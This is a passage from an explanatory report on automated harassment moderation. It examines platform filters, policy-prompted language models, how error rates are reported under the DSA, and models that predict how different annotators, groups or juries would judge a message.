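It also makes Julie read sixty replies in order to report them. Some of Blackwell's HeartMob participants doubted that their experiences were serious enough to count, and people like them may never complain. Meta accepts confirmation from an authorised representative for some kinds of content, and its rules on mass harassment may cover a coordinated attack on Julie's profile. But in most cases the company cannot tell a person who doesn't mind a message from one who has given up reporting. If a developer trained a classifier on Meta's removal decisions, both people's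 silence would count as evidence that the message was harmless.

### Reddit's filter and its moderators

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to the volunteers who run its communities. In a 2015 definition reproduced by the anti-harassment organisation Right To Be, Reddit described harassment as systematic or continued actions that torment or demean someone. The actions would also have to make a reasonable person fear for their safety or conclude that Reddit was not a safe place to express their ideas. An annotator would need to see the whole course of conduct to apply this definition.

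Reddit's harassment filter uses a large language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's enforcement teams and internal tools had removed, Android Authority reported in 2024. Its ground-truth label is therefore a past decision to act. That suits a filter meant to save moderators time, because it predicts what they would have done. But the label is a poor measure of whether somebody was harassed, since moderators also leave content up because they are busy, never saw it or think that adults should cope. Content that an older tool removed by mistake can also teach the new model to make the same mistake, much as Perspective's labels did.

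Training one filter on many communities' decisions also mixes their standards. A remark that moderators of a boxing forum would ignore might get someone banned from a support group for new mothers. According to Android Authority, Reddit's newer Rules Hub instead uses language models to judge whether a post matches the "intent" of a community's own rule, while moderators still write the rules and decide what happens when somebody breaks one. The two groups can then treat the same remark differently without either decision being an error. A newcomer who finds the boxing forum's standard intolerable still has to accept it or leave.

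### Models that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns what harassment is from thousands of labels. A policy-prompted model instead receives a written policy with each message and decides whether the message breaks it. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, with downloadable weights in October 2025. It returns its reasoning along with its decision, and a company can change its policy without retraining it. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, so the question of who should provide the labels remains open.

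Large platforms are moving the same way. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta was testing are built on large language models. In early tests, Meta's systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while reducing mistakes by more than 60%. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta announced no results on harassment. A fake login page is fraudulent whatever its victim thinks, so success in detecting one is little evidence of how well the systems would judge replies like those to Julie.

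A written policy does remove some disagreement. Röttger's annotators agreed much more often once they had detailed guidelines, and a model doesn't need to skim to save time. If the platform publishes the policy, Julie can also find and dispute the sentence that allowed a reply to stay up, which she can't do with the answers of five anonymous annotators.

Much of the remaining judgement moves to the policy's author, who has to decide whether the sender's intention matters and whether one message can be enough to count as harassment. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about two other policy-prompted models, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and add that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Hundreds of annotators make the same decisions when they label a dataset, without necessarily realising it, whereas the few employees who write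 a policy make them deliberately. The policy reflects fewer people's opinions, but those people are easier to identify.

Some of the judgement is left to the model. Suppose the policy forbids messages that "degrade" a person but doesn't mention telling people to stay off the internet. The model has to use what it learned in training to decide whether that is degrading. Hartmann and colleagues warn that some developers used Perspective to filter their training text, which removed a disproportionate amount of writing in African American English and by LGBTQ+ people. A model trained on the remaining text may understand those communities less well. They infer this from Perspective's known biases and did not test it on current moderation systems.

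An auditor could separate the influence of the policy's author from the model's by changing either the policy's wording or the model, one at a time. If rewording the policy changes the decision on a message, the author's wording made the difference. If the decision changes with a different model, the policy left room for interpretation. Neither test would show that the decision was right. To decide correctly, the model also needs facts that no policy contains, such as whether Julie had asked the sender to stop.

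### Whose judgements the models match

An overall accuracy score is a poor guide to whose judgements a model matches. Suppose that men and women label 1,000 messages, and the majority label is the same in both groups for 900 of them. The model matches this shared label on 855 of the 900. On the other 100, it matches the men's majority label 60 times and the women's 40 times. Overall, it agrees with the men's majority on 91.5% of messages and the women's on 89.5%, which looks almost equal. The 60–40 split appears only when the auditor examines the messages on which the groups differ. A similar test for harassment would compare the model's labels with those of targeted people, senders and bystanders from the same incident.

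The Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's services, has asked for evidence of how the new systems perform. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the plan, which they thought could reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers some of the worst content. But they warned that AI systems still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish tests across cultures and conflict zones.

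In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a wider study, still in progress, that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, and how to audit them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) had already tested whether models from five companies would write flyers and poems criticising governments, and found that refusal rates differed between jurisdictions. The test did not cover moderation, but the result is a reason to check whether a model also applies a harassment policy unevenly.

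In its reply to the Board's questions, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text combines "6 million" with an emoji of a juice box, and "juice" sounds a little like "Jews". A model that misses the pun has plainly misunderstood the post, and a more knowledgeable model could avoid that error. But more knowledge would not settle a dispute between two people who both understand the reply to Julie and disagree about what she should have to tolerate.

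### Error rates when the right answer is disputed

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Those that use automated tools must describe them and publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

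To count errors, a platform must compare each decision with a correct answer, and Article 15 does not specify who should provide that answer.

| What the platform counts as an error | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff reverse the removal after an appeal | 40 | 4% |
| A trained reviewer, checking every removal, would have left the post up | 120 | 12% |
| The targeted person did not mind the post | 250 | 25% |

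All three rates describe the same removals. Counting reversals gives the lowest rate, partly because many people never appeal. Asking the targeted person gives the highest, but someone who didn't mind a threat may still have received one. None of the rates includes harassment that the software missed.

Disagreement among reviewers also sets a minimum error rate, just as it limits how many annotators' answers a single label can match. Suppose the platform compares each decision with the answer of one reviewer, chosen at random. If a share *m* of reviewers hold the minority view of a message, the best possible decision contradicts the chosen reviewer with probability *m*. Two randomly chosen reviewers disagree with probability *d*, where:

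$$d = 2m(1-m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{2} \le m \le d$$

The inequality holds because *m* is never more than a half, and it also holds for averages over many messages. The lowest possible error rate is therefore between half the reviewers' disagreement rate and the full rate. In Röttger's experiment on hate speech, pairs of annotators who gave their personal views disagreed 26% of the time, so any classifier judged against their labels would have been wrong at least 13% of the time. With detailed guidelines, pairs disagreed 6% of the time, which lowered that minimum to about 3%. A platform could thus report a much lower error rate after rewriting its reviewers' instructions, even if neither its software nor anyone's opinion of the posts had improved.

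The choice of denominator can make an even larger difference. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the company's finding that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything people posted, including posts that were never considered for removal. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts and removes 200, of which 90 were harmless. It has wrongly removed 0.09% of its content, but 45% of its removals were mistakes. The share of Meta's removals that were mistakes may be much lower, but the published figure does not rule out a share that high. Meta calls its measure "enforcement precision", although precision normally means the share of removals that were correct.

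In the same report, Meta's estimate of how often people see nudity or sexual activity that breaks Instagram's rules rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected the reference labels they gave the sample. Nudity is probably easier to define than harassment, so a change in training could move an estimate for harassment at least as much.

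Meta plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are, starting with its next reports. If the model that measures violations misses the same posts as the model that removes violating posts, Meta will underestimate how many violations remain.

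## Modelling experiments: predicting more than one judgement

If a developer has kept every annotator's answer, a model can learn to predict how different people would judge a new message. Researchers have tried this in several ways, from giving each reader a personal threshold to simulating juries of annotators. Most of the experiments measured toxicity. Five of them use the same ratings, which Kumar and colleagues collected for their survey, so the results of those five are not fully independent.

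### A personal threshold on one score

The simplest approach leaves the classifier unchanged, with one score per comment, and gives each reader a personal threshold above which comments are hidden. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Perspective API's scores. Their annotators had said whether they would want to see each comment, and the researchers looked for the threshold that best matched those answers. Accuracy was 0.37 with one threshold for everybody and averaged 0.68 with a threshold for each person, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement.

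An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than tossing a coin, so it's worth checking how a rule that hides nothing would have done. Let *b* be the share of comments that people did not want to see and *f* the share that the common threshold flagged. Precision at that threshold was 0.35, so:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - b - f\,(1 - 2\times 0.35) = 0.37$$

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, *b* must be at least 0.33. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise F1, and on these figures hiding every comment would have given a higher F1 than any threshold that flagged much less. The threshold must therefore have flagged nearly everything, which means *b* is about 0.35. A rule that hid nothing would then have been right about 65% of the time, so personal thresholds were more accurate by only about three percentage points.

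The baseline is so weak because F1 does not count harmless comments that are correctly left alone. If people object to 35% of comments, hiding every comment gives an F1 of 0.52 and hiding none gives zero. Maximising F1 therefore favours a filter that hides almost everything, which has low accuracy.

Even the three points may not be real. Kumar and colleagues don't describe setting aside any ratings for testing, so they seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same answers, usually twenty. If somebody objects to seven of twenty comments and the classifier's scores are random, the most accurate threshold, picked after seeing the answers, will still be right about 69% of the time on average. This doesn't reproduce their experiment, because they picked thresholds for F1 and their annotators varied in strictness, but it means uninformative scores could produce a figure like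 0.68. For 21.6% of annotators, the best threshold was zero, which hides every comment.

Tuning the threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy little, even over the weak baseline. Separate thresholds by age group raised accuracy the most, to 44%, followed by religion at 41%. Separate thresholds by politics or LGBTQ+ identity left accuracy at 37%, and separate thresholds by race lowered it to 36%. Hiding nothing would be far more accurate, at 65%.

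A threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks comments. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83. Suppose it gives "People like you should stay off the internet" a score of 0.4. No threshold works for a reader who enjoys the first comment and hates the second, because any threshold low enough to hide the second also hides the first.

Rahaman and Sen avoided this limit by training a separate filter on each person's choices. Theirs is the only experiment here that measured harassment itself, and it comes from a 2019 workshop, although they archived it in 2026. Each annotator received 75 tweets and said which ones they wanted filtered. The researchers report that the personal filters matched people's preferences better than a general filter trained on everybody's answers. They also tested a rule that always gives a person's most common answer, which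 is the kind of baseline that the threshold experiment needed. In practice, a new user would have to judge dozens of unpleasant tweets before such a filter could learn their preferences.

### One network with many answers

A multi-annotator network needs less from each person because annotators share most of it. As Xu and Jurgens explain, a shared encoder first turns the message *x* into a list of numbers, *h*. Each annotator *j* then has a small output layer of their own, called a head, which turns *h* into a prediction of that person's answer. Training minimises the total error over the answers that the dataset contains:

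$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\,p_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here *A*ᵢ is the set of annotators who judged message *i*, *y*ᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s answer, *p*ⱼ is the prediction from that annotator's head, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The shared encoder is trained on all the annotators' answers, and each head only on its own annotator's.

Suppose the five heads for the reply to Julie give probabilities of harassment of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Most of the heads predict "not harassment", as an ordinary classifier might, but the wide spread is a sign that people are likely to disagree, so the platform could send the reply to a moderator.

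Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran tested this design in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). They also tried training a separate model for each annotator and training one model to output the list of annotators' labels, according to Zhang and Çöltekin's *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). Xu and Jurgens report that the multi-head network's uncertainty corresponded to how much annotators disagreed.

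The design suits a dataset in which a few people label thousands of messages each, but not Kumar and colleagues' ratings, because most of their annotators judged only twenty comments. Zhang and Çöltekin met this problem when they gave each of more than 2,000 annotators a separate head, often with about twenty labels or fewer to train it. Other models therefore replace the heads with embeddings, short lists of learned numbers that place annotators with similar habits close together, so that one person's answers can help to predict another's.

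Neither version can predict the answers of someone who has never labelled anything, as Julie probably hasn't, unless it has other information about them. This is one reason researchers add demographic information, which a platform might have even for people who were never annotators.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict what members of the group under attack would think of a comment. They argue that these people are usually best placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they suffer the harm and are more likely to recognise it.

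Their system has two parts. One identifies the group a comment targets, such as "Hispanic people". The other predicts a particular annotator's rating from 0 to 4, using the comment and a description of the annotator in ordinary sentences. The description might be of a white woman aged 55 to 64 who thinks religion is very important and has seen toxic comments online. The system then finds the annotators who belong to the targeted group and predicts their ratings.

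For annotators in the targeted group, the average error in predicting an individual rating fell from 0.89 points, using the text alone, to 0.73. The error in predicting the group's average rating of a comment fell from 0.76 to 0.59. These are useful gains, though some comments would have had only one or two annotators from the group, whose average may differ a lot from the wider group's. The part of the model that identifies the targeted group is also unreliable. When Fleisig and colleagues checked it on 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58 and was at least partly right for 81.

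It is less certain that the improvement comes from knowing people's demographics. In a test on all annotators, the average error was 0.88 with the text alone and 0.69 with demographic and survey answers added. But over 91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to only one annotator. If an annotator's other ratings were in the training data, the model could have used their answers to identify them, as Orlikowski and colleagues later found with unusual combinations of characteristics. Giving the model an ID number for each annotator did not help, perhaps because a language model makes better use of a sentence than of an arbitrary number.

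Another result suggests caution about small differences between these models. A model that received only the annotator's gender had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for a model that received no information about the annotator. Adding a useless fact shouldn't raise the error that much, so some of the variation may come from the training process.

The system has a more basic limit when applied to harassment. "I know which bus your daughter takes" targets Julie but no demographic group, so the first part of the system finds no target group. Even when a message does attack women, the system predicts the opinion of women who work as annotators rather than Julie's own.

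### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose predicted opinions decide the label. The developer fills twelve jury seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a conservative man. Annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions become the jurors.

The system predicts each annotator's rating from embeddings of the text, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. The idea comes from recommender systems, which use the ratings of similar viewers to predict how somebody will rate a film. A film usually has some ratings already, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the system has to rely on the comment's similarity to ones that annotators have rated.

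Next, the system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their twelve predicted ratings. It does this 100 times with different draws and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict:

$$\text{verdict}(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\in J_t}\hat{y}_j(x)\right)$$

Here *J*ₜ is the *t*-th jury and *ŷ*ⱼ(*x*) is the predicted rating from juror *j*. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and a verdict of at least 1 ("slightly toxic") counts as toxic. Taking the median keeps one unusual jury from determining the verdict. The developer can also see how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change to the allocation of seats that would reverse the verdict. The allocation can depend on the comment, so that a post mentioning #MeToo, for instance, gets six extra women.

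On 5,000 new comments, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard classifier's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the jury model's errors for the two groups were nearly the same (0.65 and 0.62). These results apply only to annotators whose other ratings the model already had.

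Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar services to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked.

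These juries changed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on contested comments. Two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose label changed, compared with 37% for the others. When predicting the judgements of the kinds of people the moderators had chosen, the jury model had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

The 14% figure combines the effects of two changes, because the moderators' juries used a different model as well as different people. Even a jury that copied the dataset's own mix of annotators might have disagreed with the standard classifier on some borderline comments. Running such a jury through the model used for the moderators' juries would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices. The error figures measure only how well the system predicts the chosen jurors' ratings, which it could do perfectly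 even for a badly chosen jury.

Some jury seats also had few matching annotators. About 1% of Kumar and colleagues' annotators were non-binary, and the test data contained only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Redrawing the jury 100 times mostly fills such a seat with the same people. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators in the dataset matched them.

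### The 2026 models

Later studies of the value of demographic information have produced conflicting results. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that earlier studies underestimated it by looking at one characteristic at a time. Their model uses an annotator's full profile, including education, politics, age and race. During training, it moves the profiles of annotators who gave a text the same label closer together and those of annotators who disagreed further apart. It then predicts each annotator's label from their profile and the text.

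In their main results on hate speech, adding profiles to the text raises the F1 score for individual labels from 0.415 to 0.725. But those scores use one text encoder, and the appendix repeats the test with two others.

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text alone | Hate speech: with profiles | Toxicity: text alone | Toxicity: with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
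| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, profiles add about one point on hate speech and three or four on toxicity. Most of the large gain with Sentence-BERT therefore comes from the text-only model's poor performance there. The smaller gains are also hard to interpret. The text-only model was trained on majority labels and the profile model on individual ones, so some of the improvement may come from the individual labels rather than the profiles.

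Almost every annotator in Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test also appeared in the training data, as did at least two-thirds of those in their toxicity test, so a detailed profile could again have identified the individual annotator. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute Orlikowski and colleagues' null result from 2023 to that study's use of a separate head for each annotator. That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the 2025 follow-up. The follow-up used no such heads and still found little benefit for new annotators, a case Zhang and Çöltekin's experiment doesn't test.

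*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses much less information about each person. Its model uses only the annotator's racial group, along with the group that the post targets. It learns one set of adjustments for each annotator group and one for each targeted group, and adds them together. With four groups of each kind, it needs eight sets, whereas treating every pairing separately would need sixteen. This matters because some pairings make up only about 1% of the data.

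To get one answer, the model weights the groups' predictions:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{a}\pi(a,t)\,f(y\mid x,a,t)$$

The function *f* gives the predicted probability that annotators from group *a* would give label *y* to message *x*, which targets group *t*. The weight *π*(*a*, *t*) sets how much group *a*'s view counts, and the weights for each targeted group sum to 1. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group. On a hate speech dataset, their model had an average F1 score of 0.65 across groups, compared with 0.55 for a model that followed Fleisig and colleagues' method of describing the annotator in words. For those scores, people had already identified the targeted group. When software had to identify it, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.49, and Gupta and colleagues' model missed about half of the posts it should have flagged.

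Anyone can inspect this design's value judgement by reading the weights. But giving all the weight to one group does not resolve disagreement within that group, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs.

### Whom the models predict badly

Researchers have also organised competitions for models that learn from disagreement. The best known is Learning with Disagreements, whose 2023 edition included datasets on hate speech, offensive tweets and abuse of chatbots. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third edition, in 2025, added datasets on sarcasm and irony. Success on these newer datasets would be only indirect evidence of how well a model judges harassment, although a model that misses sarcasm will also misjudge many insults.

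A competition usually ranks models by their average performance, which can hide people whose judgements every model predicts badly. In October 2026, Lowmanstone and colleagues looked for such people by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included multi-annotator networks and methods from recommender systems, and none used demographic information. The datasets covered humour, politeness and emotion as well as hate speech and toxicity.

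For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people gave a different answer to the same text. They compared this with the algorithms' errors in predicting the annotator's answers, using only the answers held back from training. Within a dataset, the error was 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for annotators who were one standard deviation more likely to disagree with others. The error is the average squared gap between prediction and answer, divided by the square of the scale's range. For a model that predicts only yes or no, 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred.

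That average effect is modest, but it appeared whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out. It is also a problem for methods meant to represent people outside the majority. Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current algorithms tend to favour people with popular opinions.

Careless annotators could produce the same pattern, because no algorithm can predict random answers. Without repeated judgements, the study could not distinguish them from annotators with unusual but settled opinions.

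Lowmanstone and colleagues expected bigger errors for people who had supplied fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. They suggest that someone who shares little data with a personalised system may not be much worse off. This evidence is only correlational, because they compared people who had given different numbers of ratings and did not test what happens when one person withholds some.

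They also advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably improve the scores, but if they tell annotators to set their own feelings aside, as Röttger and colleagues' did, the scores may improve because the labels no longer contain the opinions that were hard to predict.

### Stereotypes, privacy and the choice of jury

Predicting a woman's answer from the answers of other women risks stereotyping her and committing the ecological fallacy. Jury learning reduces this risk by drawing real individuals and showing the developer where each one falls within their group. But the median verdict brings back some of the problem. If most women in the dataset would call a message harmless and a few would find it frightening, most of the women on a typical jury will be ones who would call it harmless, however many seats the developer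 gives women.

More detailed information about individuals would reduce stereotyping but make the privacy problem worse. Sexual orientation and experience of abuse may help predict somebody's ratings, but both are sensitive. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a system could ask for less, because their model did about as well with three answers (race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem) as with full demographic information. Gordon and colleagues recommend warning annotators that others might recover their personal details from a model. Personal filters create a different kind of sensitive record, because a list of the messages that upset Julie most would help someone who wanted to upset her.

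Personal models can also learn to let abuse through. In the threshold experiment, anyone who objected to nothing got the maximum threshold, so the filter would hide almost nothing from them. That is right for someone who doesn't mind such messages. But if someone doubts that what happened to them counts as harassment, as some HeartMob users did, a filter trained on their choices would keep showing them abuse. A platform could reduce this risk by letting people reset their filters, or by always hiding some kinds of message until the reader asks to see them.

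The opposite problem can arise when a group of users wants to see attacks on others. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. Their method shows which jurors were chosen, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is fair.

Small changes to the jury can change the verdict. Suppose the system predicts that women would give the reply to Julie an average rating of 1.3 and men 0.8. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.05, so the reply counts as toxic. If two of the women are replaced with men, the average falls to 0.97 and the reply counts as harmless, even though the predicted ratings for women and men are the same as before.

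In jury learning, the developer or moderator chooses the jurors alone unless the platform decides otherwise, whereas lawyers for both sides can challenge the selection in an American court. The 18 moderators in the study chose diverse juries, but the moderators were all under 35 and mostly White, and they had no commercial reason to prefer one result. Gordon and colleagues propose that companies publish their juries, let outsiders try different ones, and allow affected people to object to the selection. They also warn that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Policy-prompted language models raise a similar difficulty, but the choice is in the wording of the policy rather than the selection of jurors.

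Better predictions will not settle who should decide whose judgements count. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness tests in this field measure how a model's errors differ between groups without defining what would be fair. A model could predict women's and men's judgements equally well and still leave a platform to decide how much weight to give each group. Fleisig and colleagues describe their priority for the targeted group as a value judgement that others may reject. They defend it by arguing that majority vote also favours some people, but does so without making clear whose views are ignored.

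### Hiding a message or removing it

Much of this difficulty disappears if the platform only has to decide what one reader sees. Julie can hide the reply "People like you should stay off the internet" while the blogger's followers still read it. The platform can predict a separate answer for each of them, so it doesn't need a jury. Removing the reply for everyone requires a single decision, which will go against somebody's judgement whenever people disagree.

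However, a personal filter satisfies more readers than a single decision for everyone only when its accuracy on a message is higher than the share of readers in the majority. Suppose a filter predicts each reader's preference correctly 80% of the time. If 40 of 100 readers would want a message hidden, showing it to everyone satisfies 60, while the filter satisfies about 80. If 95 would want it hidden, hiding it from everyone satisfies 95, while the filter still satisfies only about 80. Platforms would therefore gain most from personal filters on contested messages, provided that the filters work well on them.

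A personal filter would give many people only part of what they want. In 70% of the cases where Kumar and colleagues' annotators did not want to see a comment themselves, they also thought it should not be allowed online. The survey asked the two questions next to each other, which may have encouraged matching answers.

Part of the harm of harassment can come from what other people see. If someone posts Julie's home address, hiding the post from her does not protect her, because strangers can still read it. A filter that hides "I know which bus your daughter takes" may spare Julie some distress, but it may also keep her from warning her daughter or calling the police. The platform would still have to decide whether to remove the message, keep a copy as evidence or act against the sender, and it cannot make those decisions separately for each reader.
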